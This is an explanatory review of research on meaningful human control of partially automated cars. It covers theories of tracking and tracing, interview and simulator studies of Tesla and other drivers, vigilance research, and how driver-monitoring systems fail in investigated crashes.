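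The rising score is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the increase is built in. The knowledge term grows with each encounter, whatever happens in it. More knowledge also lowers the safety score the car requires. With a clean record and the starting knowledge of 0.4, the safety score must exceed 1.25 times the progress score. As knowledge approaches 1, that threshold falls towards half the progress score. The car may therefore overtake sooner partly because it accepts smaller margins.

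Adding the scores for tracking and tracing also conflicts with the theory, which requires both. A car could score well overall on tracking alone, even if nobody understood it. Calvert and Mecacci multiply knowledge by capacity because neither is useful without the other, and the same reasoning applies to tracking and tracing. Finally, the knowledge in the simulation belongs to the car, whereas the tracing condition concerns what people understand. A car that changes with experience may even become harder for its driver to understand.

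### Improving control after the sale

In their 2024 handbook chapter, Calvert and colleagues distinguish two ways in which changes to a car or its driver can improve control after the car is sold. In "explicit distal updating", somebody outside the car deliberately changes the car or the driver, for example with new software or a training course. In "implicit proximal updating", the driver or the car learns from events on the road, and might, for example, keep a longer distance after a near-collision. Calvert and colleagues advise manufacturers to bring the car's built-in reasons as close as possible to human ones and then add a safety buffer, such as extra time for a handover.

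Their first case concerns entertainment. At the end of 2020, Tesla began to allow games on the central screen while the car was moving. Tesla said they were for passengers only, but nothing stopped drivers from playing when they were supposed to be supervising the car. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars in late 2021, and within about a week Tesla locked the games whenever the car was in motion. The same year, Mercedes-Benz found that some of its cars could show television and internet pages during driving, reported this to NHTSA and recalled the cars. Calvert and colleagues count both corrections as improvements in control. But Tesla had also allowed the games through an update, so updates can make control worse too.

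The second case involves updating the driver. Authorities or manufacturers can train her, which is explicit distal updating. General Motors has also applied for a patent on a system that would coach drivers on the road while the car learned what each driver could do. Calvert and colleagues class this learning as implicit.

The third case is self-learning cars. Engineers usually train the software in these cars to meet a technical target, such as a minimum accuracy in detecting objects. The software can meet its target and still misidentify a lorry crossing the road, which no human wanted. Calvert and colleagues recommend a built-in check against a basic set of human reasons, and connections between subsystems that carry those reasons through the whole chain of decisions, but they do not specify how to build either.

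An update that improves tracking can also weaken tracing. If new software changes when a car brakes, a driver used to the old version will predict its braking poorly until she learns of the change.

### Veluwenkamp's objection

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the theory of meaningful human control has confused two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that lead somebody to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

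Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons as intentions, plans, goals, values and norms. Veluwenkamp replies that a car should track normative reasons, because tracking is based on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which depends on them. In that theory, a drug addict with irresistible cravings is strongly motivated but lacks control, because she cannot act on her good reasons to stop.

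Suppose a driver wants to overtake because she believes the other lane is empty, but a motorcycle is hidden in a dip. Her belief motivates her to pull out, but the motorcycle is a normative reason to wait. The proximity scale can handle this case if we take into account her plan to arrive safely. It works less well when the plan itself rests on a mistake. If she is rushing to catch a train that she doesn't know is cancelled, her plan favours speed even though she has no good reason to hurry. Veluwenkamp would keep the scale and put normative reasons on it at every level.

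He points out that his proposal creates a further problem. Supporters of the theory also use tracking to work out who is responsible. In the Delft paper on lorry platoons, for example, drivers are responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions. But some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, hold that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. If a crash would cause suffering, the driver, the designer and the regulator all have the same reason to prevent it. A car that responds to this reason is not responding to any particular person's reason, so tracking cannot identify who is responsible.

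Veluwenkamp offers supporters three replies:

- They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. This would make the theory incompatible with utilitarianism and many similar views.
- They can say that tracking concerns motivating reasons after all, which always belong to somebody. They would then need a new justification, because theories of individual responsibility would no longer support them.
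- They can stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Tracking would require only that the car respond to good reasons and relevant facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

He prefers the last reply, which is the most attractive of the three. It gives each condition a clear role and requires little change to the theory, since tracing already concerns who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. In practice, though, designers can no longer find the right reasons simply by asking drivers what they want. Somebody has to decide which facts are good reasons and when the car may act on them against the driver's wishes.

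### When the driver cannot take over

A car can track human reasons without anyone holding the wheel. Mecacci and colleagues argue that people can control a system without actively doing anything, as long as it responds to their reasons and they satisfy the tracing condition. They would give driving tasks back to the driver only where no other arrangement met these two conditions better. Whether the car still tracks human reasons when the driver cannot take over therefore depends on what it relies on the driver to do.

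Suppose a driver faints on the motorway. In a Level 2 car, tracking fails at once, because the car relied partly on her eyes and hands to respond to hazards that its sensors miss. Tracking fails even if the road stays clear, since the condition concerns what would happen if a hazard appeared. A Level 3 car still responds to the road, so tracking can hold until the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. After that, tracking depends on whether the car can make itself safe. If the automated mode never relies on the driver, the car can keep following her plan to get home.

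By then, however, going home may be the wrong plan. She has a good reason to go to hospital, but the car cannot respond to it unless something detects that she is ill. In terms of Veluwenkamp's distinction, the car tracks what she intended when she set off, but not what she now has reason to want.

Some designs would deliberately prevent the driver from taking over, as John's car did. Mecacci and colleagues describe a zebra crossing where the pedestrian's reasons come first, followed by the driver's, the manufacturer's and the road authority's. Each party's reasons keep their priority only if they respect the reasons of everyone later in the list. A driver who refuses to stop for a pedestrian crossing lawfully loses control of the car. A pedestrian who blocks the road to annoy people loses priority, and the driver may then sound the horn or steer carefully around them, but the car will still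 not hit the pedestrian.

Here, taking control away from the driver improves tracking, because her intention conflicts with reasons that matter more. Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge that their design presumes the car can assess this conflict correctly. If John had realised that robbers had staged the accident, he would have had an excellent reason to drive on, but he could not have made the car respond to it. Before locking a driver out, a manufacturer would need evidence that its car assesses such situations better than drivers do. Neither the stories nor the simulations provide this evidence.

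## What tests with drivers show about their control

The stories and simulations about tracking do not show what real drivers know, expect and feel. Researchers at Delft therefore applied the tracking and tracing conditions to interviews with Tesla users, and later to an experiment in a driving simulator. The studies give reason to doubt that drivers who feel in control are in control. All of these drivers were supervising Level 2 systems, so the results do not cover standby drivers.

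### Interviews with Tesla users

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users by video between February and June 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023). The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The participants used Autopilot, which was designed for motorways, and 82% also had FSD Beta, unfinished software that extended automated driving to city streets. Tesla warned users that FSD Beta "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel.

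The interviewers did not ask about meaningful human control. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked for it afterwards in 99 of the transcripts. A program picked out passages in which a word for a driving task, such as "brake", came shortly before or after a word about safety or trust. The researchers then judged how the driver felt and whether the car had done what the driver expected, which they took as the sign that it tracked the driver's reasons. Their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane add up as follows:

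| How the driver felt | Passages where the car acted on the driver's reasons | Passages where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Distrustful | 1 | 9 |

The car had failed to act on drivers' reasons every time they felt unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 passages in which they felt safe.

The 13 passages describe very different situations. One driver felt safe despite sudden braking because a foot on the accelerator made it easy to override. The car failed here, but the car and driver together could still respond to the driver's reasons, which is how a Level 2 car is supposed to work. Another driver doubted the car's choice of lane until it proved faster ten seconds later. The car did not do what this driver expected at that moment, but it served the more distal aim of getting ahead, so it arguably succeeded on the proximity scale. A third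 driver felt safe because the car seemed to be the better driver. This case is the most worrying because the feeling of safety rested on the driver's opinion of the car, not on any ability to correct it.

The perfect match between feeling unsafe and failed tracking is also weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because both judgements come from the same few sentences, and people who explain why they felt unsafe will usually describe something the car did wrong.

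In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) used the same interviews to apply two tests to four safety features. They asked whether the feature had worked as Tesla describes it, and whether the driver had felt safe and trusted it. Blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance passed both tests in more than 80% of the relevant passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. They sometimes detected a hazard that the driver had missed, but drivers also reported that the car braked for no reason, and one had to steer around a piece of wood that the car would have hit.

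Sometimes a feature worked as described but the driver still disliked the result. One car stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles for its driver's comfort. Another braked hard for a vehicle that was turning across the road about 200 metres ahead, and its driver worried about being hit from behind.

The 2025 analysis treats a driver's feelings of safety and trust as evidence that the car met the driver's expectations, although the 2024 analysis found that the two do not always go together. One driver trusted the car to stay in its lane and so paid less attention to where it was. The 2025 analysis counts this as successful tracking, but that driver would probably also be slower to notice if the car drifted.

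### What the drivers understood

Suryana and colleagues took their criteria for tracing from Tesla's instructions. Under these criteria, drivers should know that they must stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel, be able to correct the car, and accept responsibility for it. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 mentioned keeping one. Sixteen said that what they did with their hands depended on the system, 26 said this about their alertness and 28 about their readiness to intervene. Drivers were generally more careful with FSD Beta than with Autopilot, which they trusted more. One driver rested both hands under the wheel on the motorway and jiggled it in response to Autopilot's attention prompts.

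These answers show whether drivers knew and followed the rules, not whether they had the understanding of the car that tracing requires. A driver can know that she must hold the wheel without knowing which obstacles the car misses. The interviews contain only scattered evidence about drivers' understanding. One driver knew that bright sunlight could blind a side camera. Another believed that the car detected almost nothing approaching from the side, while a third had received a warning about a car veering in from the next lane. Nordhoff and colleagues also found that some drivers used Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and attributed this to misunderstanding or lack of experience.

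Drivers were clearer about their responsibility. Nineteen of the 99 said they had to maintain control and responsibility, and one expected that blaming Autopilot in court would fail. The researchers counted only drivers who raised the point, so the other 80 may have agreed. But accepting responsibility did not guarantee careful supervision. Several drivers told the interviewers they had hung weights on the steering wheel to defeat the system's check that their hands were on it.

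In their 2025 analysis, the researchers conclude that Autopilot and FSD Beta do not fully satisfy the conditions for meaningful human control. The interviews support this conclusion for drivers. The researchers assessed only drivers because Tesla's terms make the driver responsible, but an engineer at Tesla could also satisfy the tracing condition.

### An experiment with silent failures

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* tested how quickly drivers correct an automated car's mistake, which interviews cannot show. In the study, 24 volunteers aged 23 to 36 drove a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour on a two-lane road and had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles approached. The volunteers could steer but not brake or accelerate. At some point in every automated trial,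 the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened.

The researchers compared two ways of sharing the steering:

- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time, so the driver feels what the automation is doing and can push against it.
- In traded control, the automation steers until the driver applies more than a small force, then gives way completely. It gradually resumes once the driver has stopped applying force for more than a second.

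Each volunteer drove once manually and then four times in each automated mode, in random order. After each automated trial they rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. The researchers had predicted how five behavioural measures would relate to the feeling of sufficient control:

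| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Relation to feeling in control |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the car began to swerve | Shorter | Slower reactions went with more felt control |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | None found |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower | None found |
| How often the driver reversed the steering | No difference found | None found |
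| Jerkiness of the car's path | No difference found | None found |

None of the five predictions about felt control held, and the result for reaction time was the opposite of what the researchers expected, with slower drivers feeling more in control. They suggest that a driver who reacts late has to make a larger correction and so may feel that she is doing more. They doubt that overconfidence made people slow, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. This doesn't rule out overconfidence, since their analysis had already adjusted for the difference between the modes, and confident drivers could still have been slower within each mode.

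The researchers tested 15 predicted links between the ratings and behaviour and confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. This result remains statistically significant after a standard correction for running 15 tests, but the surprising result for reaction time (p = 0.014) does not. Feeling responsible did not have the predicted link with either the number of times drivers overrode the automation or how far the car strayed from its programmed path.

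In exploratory comparisons, volunteers rated shared control higher than the other mode for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. They felt highly responsible in both modes, to about the same degree. The researchers had told them beforehand that they would need to intervene, and this seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, whether or not the design helped them intervene.

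### Feeling in control and being in control

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* links this experience to the feeling of responsibility, which raises legal and ethical problems when the line between human and machine control is unclear.

A computer can make people feel more in control while reducing what they contribute. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked 60 people to follow a moving target with a joystick. The participants were not told that a computer was reducing their errors by a fixed percentage. They felt more in control as the computer helped more, and this feeling began to decline only when the computer removed more than 90% of the error. When the joystick had no effect, they felt less in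 control than without help.

Automation does not always have this effect. Ueda and colleagues describe an earlier flight-simulator experiment in which people felt less in control with each step of a manoeuvre that the computer took over. One difference is that people in the joystick task kept moving the stick throughout, so drivers whose hands stay busy may still feel in control after the car has taken over most of the steering. This could partly explain why volunteers in the Delft experiment preferred shared control, though they also reacted faster and stayed farther from the motorcycle.

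The gap between how much control drivers feel and their ability to prevent harm also appears in the Delft experiment. The closest measure of that ability was how near drivers came to hitting the motorcycle, and it had no detectable relation to how much control they felt. The one confirmed link involves the feeling that the car understood the driver's intentions, which was unfounded because the car followed a recorded path and could not understand anyone's intentions. A manufacturer could probably improve drivers' ratings of this understanding just by making the wheel easier to turn.

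Each measure therefore bears on a different part of the theory:

- Ratings of control, safety and trust describe the driver's experience. They do not establish that the car tracks her reasons or that she could correct it.
- Reaction time and time to collision show how well a driver corrected the car in one particular event. In a Level 2 car, which relies on her corrections, this is part of tracking.
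- Opposing forces on the wheel show that the car is not following the driver's immediate intention. They do not show whether the driver or the car is making the mistake.
- Ratings of responsibility concern the moral half of tracing. They leave open whether the driver understands the car well enough to fulfil that responsibility.

The researchers measured understanding only by asking volunteers whether they felt they understood the car. Pausing the simulation to question drivers, as Verhagen and colleagues proposed for robot operators, would be a better test. The researchers suggest that manufacturers seeking approval could submit results from such experiments to the authorities, but high ratings alone would be poor evidence that drivers can prevent a crash.

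### Suryana's dissertation

The interview analyses and a version of the simulator study also appear in Suryana's dissertation, defended in June 2026, alongside designs for a car that responds to human reasons. One design chooses between possible paths by scoring how well each serves the reasons of everyone affected. It gives most weight to the safety of vulnerable road users, then to traffic rules and then to efficiency. A penalty prevents any weighting from ignoring somebody's reasons completely, although a small weight may not be enough to change which path the car takes.

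This design adds a layer to an existing control system, so engineers would not have to replace the software that steers the car. Suryana tested it on a simple overtaking manoeuvre, using reasons mainly from experts in Western countries. The drivers in the interviews and the simulator used cars without this design, so their experiences cannot show whether a car designed to respond to reasons would give people more control or make them feel that they had more.

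Suryana concludes that driving data can reveal tracking in individual events, but can reveal tracing only alongside information about what drivers understand and accept. The conclusion about tracing is sound, since two drivers can make the same movement with very different beliefs about the car. The conclusion about tracking goes further than the experiment supports, because only one of the 15 predicted links held and most measures covered a whole trial, not a single event.

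One proposition that Suryana offered to defend with the dissertation is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews partly support this, because drivers relaxed when they trusted the system. But they mainly became less attentive and less ready to act, and some still said that any crash would be their fault. The simulator trials cannot show whether the proposition is right, because every automated trial contained a hazard. If it is right, improving a Level 2 car could weaken the driver's sense of responsibility without reducing the driver's duty to supervise.

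### What these samples can show about ordinary drivers

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed an atypical group of drivers, recruited through online Tesla communities. Ninety-one per cent were men and 30% were engineers. Tesla had also chosen who received FSD Beta, favouring prominent owners, such as presidents of Tesla clubs, and drivers with high safety scores. On average, the participants had used Autopilot for more than two years.

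A sample of experienced enthusiasts can show that a problem exists. If they let their attention wander or misjudge where Autopilot works, experience and interest in the technology do not reliably prevent these lapses. The sample cannot show how common the problem is, because ordinary drivers may understand the system less well but may also trust it less and be less inclined to experiment with it. Participants may also have described themselves as more careful than they are, and there were no recordings of their driving to check.

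The evidence from the simulator has almost the opposite limitations. Researchers could measure what the volunteers did, but most volunteers were students or academics, many had little experience of automated cars, and none could be hurt. They also met eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving, after being warned that the system might fail. A commuter may go for months without a serious failure, so the volunteers' reactions are weak evidence of how a commuter would respond to a first one. The experiment is more informative about the two steering modes, because every volunteer used both under the same conditions. But with only 24 volunteers, it can't rule out the links with behaviour that it failed to find.

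## How well drivers supervise an automated car

A Level 2 car responds to human reasons only as long as its driver notices what it misses. The driver usually has nothing to correct, and psychologists established long before cars could steer themselves that people are poor at watching for rare events. Recordings from real roads now show how drivers supervise the car, and how far cameras and steering sensors can keep them attentive.

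### Vigilance and the ironies of automation

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators on long patrols missed signals. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in equal steps. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key when they saw this. In two-hour sessions, they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour than during it. Mackworth published the results in 1948, and psychologists now call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. They measure it by counting missed signals and timing responses. They still disagree about whether it comes from boredom or from the effort of sustained attention.

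In 1983 another psychologist, Lisanne Bainbridge, described what this means for automated industrial plants in "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to check the automation and do whatever the designers could not automate. The operator has to watch a process in which little happens, then handle the most difficult situations with skills that have faded from disuse.

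Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, expect the same of drivers, who may have to think through actions they once performed automatically. They also point out that the first assistance systems took over tasks drivers already do well, such as controlling speed, and left drivers the harder ones.

### What draws attention away from the road

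A driver has situation awareness when she perceives what is around her, understands what it means and can predict what will happen next. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on using vibration to tell drivers about road conditions, says that drivers lose this awareness because their role is passive and they may be doing other things. Researchers can measure situation awareness by pausing a simulator to question the driver. They cannot stop the traffic on a real road, so there they usually record where drivers look, which is easier to measure but less informative.

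Drivers come to trust an automated car because it keeps getting things right. Researchers measure this trust with questionnaires, or infer it from how long drivers are willing to look away. In a survey for the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, drivers became more comfortable with not monitoring the automation closely as they gained experience. Trust also depends on who made the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes, cites a survey of owners of three makes of Level 2 car in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the make, and those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving.

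Drivers' experience with an automated system can justify trusting it in ordinary traffic without showing them where it will fail. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 miles per hour, because false alarms might make it brake for a sign or a bridge. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. A driver could commute behind moving traffic for a year, find the system dependable every day, and never learn how it would respond to a stopped car.

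Drivers turn to other activities partly because supervising is monotonous. A review that *Buzz Buzz* cites found this tendency in simulators and on real roads. Researchers measure it by recording drivers with in-car cameras for several weeks and counting how often they eat, groom themselves or handle a phone, with and without the automation.

### Counting what a driver must be able to do

Heikoop and colleagues tried to quantify what automation changes for the driver. They used a classification that the engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983:

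- Skill-based behaviour happens without conscious attention, like steering for an experienced driver.
- Rule-based behaviour follows a learned rule or procedure, such as giving way.
- Knowledge-based behaviour is needed in unfamiliar situations, where a person has to work out what to do.

For each type, they counted what a newly licensed European driver needs at each level of automation. A range means the number depends on the system and where it operates.

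| Type of behaviour | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 128 | 127 to 114 | 114 | 114 to 43 |
| Rules | 254 | 255 to 250 | 250 | 250 to 66, or 69 after a crash |
| Knowledge | 65 | 65 to 81 | 81 | 81 to 34 |

The 128 skills come from a European working group's list of what a candidate needs for a driving test, and the 254 rules come from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. No comparable list existed for unfamiliar situations, so the researchers compiled one from descriptions of advanced driving courses, including skills such as handling a skid and anticipating what other road users will do. They then worked out what each assistance system on sale took over from the driver or added to the driver's job. The additions mostly concern supervision, such as understanding which tasks the car is doing and which are left to the driver, and knowing when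 it is safe to do something else.

At Level 3, the high end of each range is for a system that works only in a narrow domain, such as a motorway traffic jam. Its driver still needs everything a Level 2 driver needs. The low end is for a system that works almost everywhere and leaves the driver little to do beyond preparation, such as checking the tyres and lights. The researchers call the Level 3 figure for knowledge an estimate because nobody knew which new situations such cars would create.

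The behaviours a driver must be able to perform add up to 447 at Level 0 and 445 at Level 2, but these totals understate how much partial automation changes driving because they count every behaviour equally. Checking the oil counts as much as an emergency stop, and an action that a driver performs every second counts as much as one she may never need. The 14 skills that disappear at Level 2 include much of the continuous work of controlling speed and position. Losing them changes a drive far more than a fall of 11% suggests, because the work that remains is mostly watching. The count also doesn't measure how long a person must keep up a task, which is the subject of vigilance research.

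The low figures for Level 3 are also easy to misread because they describe what the driver does while the system is driving. A standby driver who has to take over needs all the Level 0 abilities at once. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that relying on the driver as a fallback "appears to be misplaced". Their count shows how large the sudden change in demands can be, but not how often drivers fail to meet those demands, because the researchers did not test any drivers. They acknowledge this and suggest weighting tasks by importance or frequency.

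The knowledge figures also depend on how the researchers sorted the material. An earlier version of the work, *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (Heikoop and Hagenzieker, 2018), counted 64 behaviours in four categories. The later paper added a category for behaviour that depends on the driver's own state and actions, and counted 65. The difference is small, but another team using other course descriptions could have reached a quite different number.

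### Supervision on real roads

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has lent cars to volunteers and filmed them for a month at a time. In the first trial with a Volvo, described in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the Pilot Assist system as at the start. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

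Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, repeated the analysis with 29 new volunteers, in three groups whose cars had different versions of the software. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), all three groups did more visual and manual side activities with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but throughout the month its drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. The groups were small and drove a 2017 model, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

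In a newer American study, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) also found that drivers tended to shift their attention away from driving when Level 2 systems were on, compared with when the same systems were available but off. Drivers who were new to Level 2 took longer over tasks on the centre screen and instrument panel than experienced ones. Experience may therefore make drivers both quicker at side tasks and more willing to start them.

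Looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). Researchers used data from safe-driving apps and found that drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes. Police reports recorded phone use in less than 1% of the same crashes. The figures cover all kinds of driving and include phone use for navigation, and people who install such an app may be more careful than most. But they suggest that studies of partial-automation crashes that rely on police reports will miss most of the distraction.

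For individual crashes, the car's own recordings may be better evidence. On a February night in 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at about 75 miles per hour in its hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary car in its lane on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the other driver. A camera recorded that the Ford's driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the central screen. He looked at the road for only one second in total, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, while the car covered about 170 metres. Neither he nor the car braked, although the vehicle in front had swerved out of the way moments earlier. The NTSB concluded that he had enough time to see and avoid the stopped car, and attributed his failure to do so to distraction and overreliance on the automation. It had reached similar conclusions in earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes, and distraction also played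 a part in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

### How cars monitor their drivers

Manufacturers use two main methods to check that a driver is supervising. A torque sensor measures the turning force on the steering wheel, which the system uses to infer that somebody is holding it. A camera facing the driver estimates her head position and gaze direction, and software assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen or the central screen. A Level 3 car needs a different check, because a standby driver is allowed to look away as long as she can still respond.

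Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of a driver's attention. IIHS lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which then monitored drivers by torque alone, to 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

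The opposite error is more dangerous, because a weight can produce the force with nobody in the driver's seat. *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily, describes a drunk man who fitted a device to fool his car's driver monitoring, switched on the Level 2 system and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car drove until it stopped near his destination, blocking the road. A court sentenced him to a month and a half in detention. Such devices matter more as the technology spreads. The article puts the share of new cars in China with Level 2 systems at 70.5% in 2026.

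A camera is harder to fool, but much depends on what the manufacturer counts as distraction. In the 2022 Mach-E, warnings escalated as follows:

1. After the driver had looked away from the road for 5 seconds without a break, the car displayed a warning. It added a chime unless she was looking at the instrument panel, where the warning appeared.
2. If she had received only the visual warning and kept looking away, the chime followed 3 seconds later.
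3. If she still did not look up, the car added a continuous sound and a warning she could feel.
4. Finally, the car slowed to 10 kilometres an hour or stopped.

A glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the 5-second timer. In the San Antonio crash, the driver's glances kept resetting it, so the software classified him as attentive until impact. He had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

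Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, has stricter criteria for its top scores. A car must warn a driver who looks away for 3 seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. The driver in San Antonio had exceeded the 10-second total, so a car that met these criteria would probably have warned him again, unless he had looked at the road for 2 seconds in between. It is less certain that another warning would have helped, since two had already failed to keep him watching the road.

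Drivers in the Tesla trial adapted to the warnings. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%, because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. Around each reminder, they also spent more time looking away, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel than they had at first. A manufacturer that looked only at escalations would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive. Drivers differed widely, though. The car locked drivers out of Autopilot 16 times for ignoring the entire sequence of warnings, and 12 of these lockouts involved the same person.

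When IIHS first rated the safeguards of partial automation systems in 2024, only one system earned an acceptable rating, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* lists common faults, including reminders that came too late or were too weak. The European Union requires distraction warnings in all new cars from July 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement, and NTSB has asked the road safety regulator to introduce one.

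The NTSB also wants manufacturers to design the automation so that it keeps drivers involved. It cites research showing that drivers stay more engaged when they can easily steer together with the system, even though the car then holds its lane less precisely. Other research it cites found that drivers did considerably more side activities with newer systems, which steer for longer without interruption, than with older ones from the same manufacturer. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, because the improved steering made drivers worse supervisors.

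### Eyes on the road and mind on the road

A week after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on a motorway in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. This time the monitoring software recorded that the Mach-E's driver had been looking at the windscreen throughout the five seconds before the crash. She had been drinking, and a photograph from the car's camera showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

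The NTSB recreated the position with another driver in the same model. When he looked at a phone held there, the software consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera sat on the steering column and pointed at the driver's face, so it could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the glass. Ford had not designed it to detect alcohol impairment or drowsiness. A separate feature checked the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it worked only when she was steering the car herself.

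Better cameras could solve the problem of detecting phone use, but they can't solve the problem of a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else, because mind-wandering involves no visible object. To study it, researchers often give drivers a mental task that requires no looking and check whether their eye movements change. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) did this with 29 people in a simulator, varying the traffic and the use of adaptive cruise control. However, a set mental task only approximates daydreaming, because the driver knows she is doing it and can put it aside when she needs to attend to the traffic.

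A driver may see a hazard but fail to act because they expect the automation to deal with it. The NTSB cites a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues for this danger. No measure of attention will reveal the driver's mistake about the car, because a gaze camera would correctly show that the driver was looking at the obstacle.

### Evidence that drivers do intervene

Supervising a car differs from watching Mackworth's clock, because traffic is more varied and drivers often have something to do. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of a Level 2 system switching off, from 364 drivers on 2,585 drives, or about six per drive. In many of these cases, the driver wanted to turn or change lanes. Wang and Zhou excluded those, leaving 6,206 in which the driver continued in the same lane or behind the same vehicle.

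In 65.6% of the cases where these drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off. They were also more likely to take over when their car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted. Both findings suggest that many drivers watch how the car behaves and take over when it brakes later than they would.

This is good evidence that attentive supervision happens, but it does not show how often supervision fails. The recordings include only occasions when the system switched off, so they would leave out a driver who missed a hazard and was lucky. The 65.6% also partly reflects how the systems work, since drivers often switch them off by pressing the brake. Intervening did not end the danger at once. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, and in 78.5% of these the shortest time to collision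 was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before.

Automation may not be the only cause of distraction. In the AAA Foundation's road study, drivers did more side activities as the weeks went by, but the increase did not depend on whether they were using automation. The researchers suggest that drivers may have become more comfortable multitasking in the cars they had been given. This is a reason for caution about trials that only compare the first week with the last. Growing comfort does not explain the results from the Volvo trials or from Klauer and colleagues, who compared driving with and without automation.

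Some forms of assistance clearly prevent crashes. A study announced in March 2026 by the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, found that cars with automatic emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for property damage (Axios, *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, 2026). According to the car-buying site Edmunds, an earlier comparison of BMW and Mini models linked emergency braking to a 13% reduction in claims for damage to other people's property, and a package that added adaptive cruise control to a 25% reduction. A more advanced package that also centred the car in its lane brought almost no further improvement.

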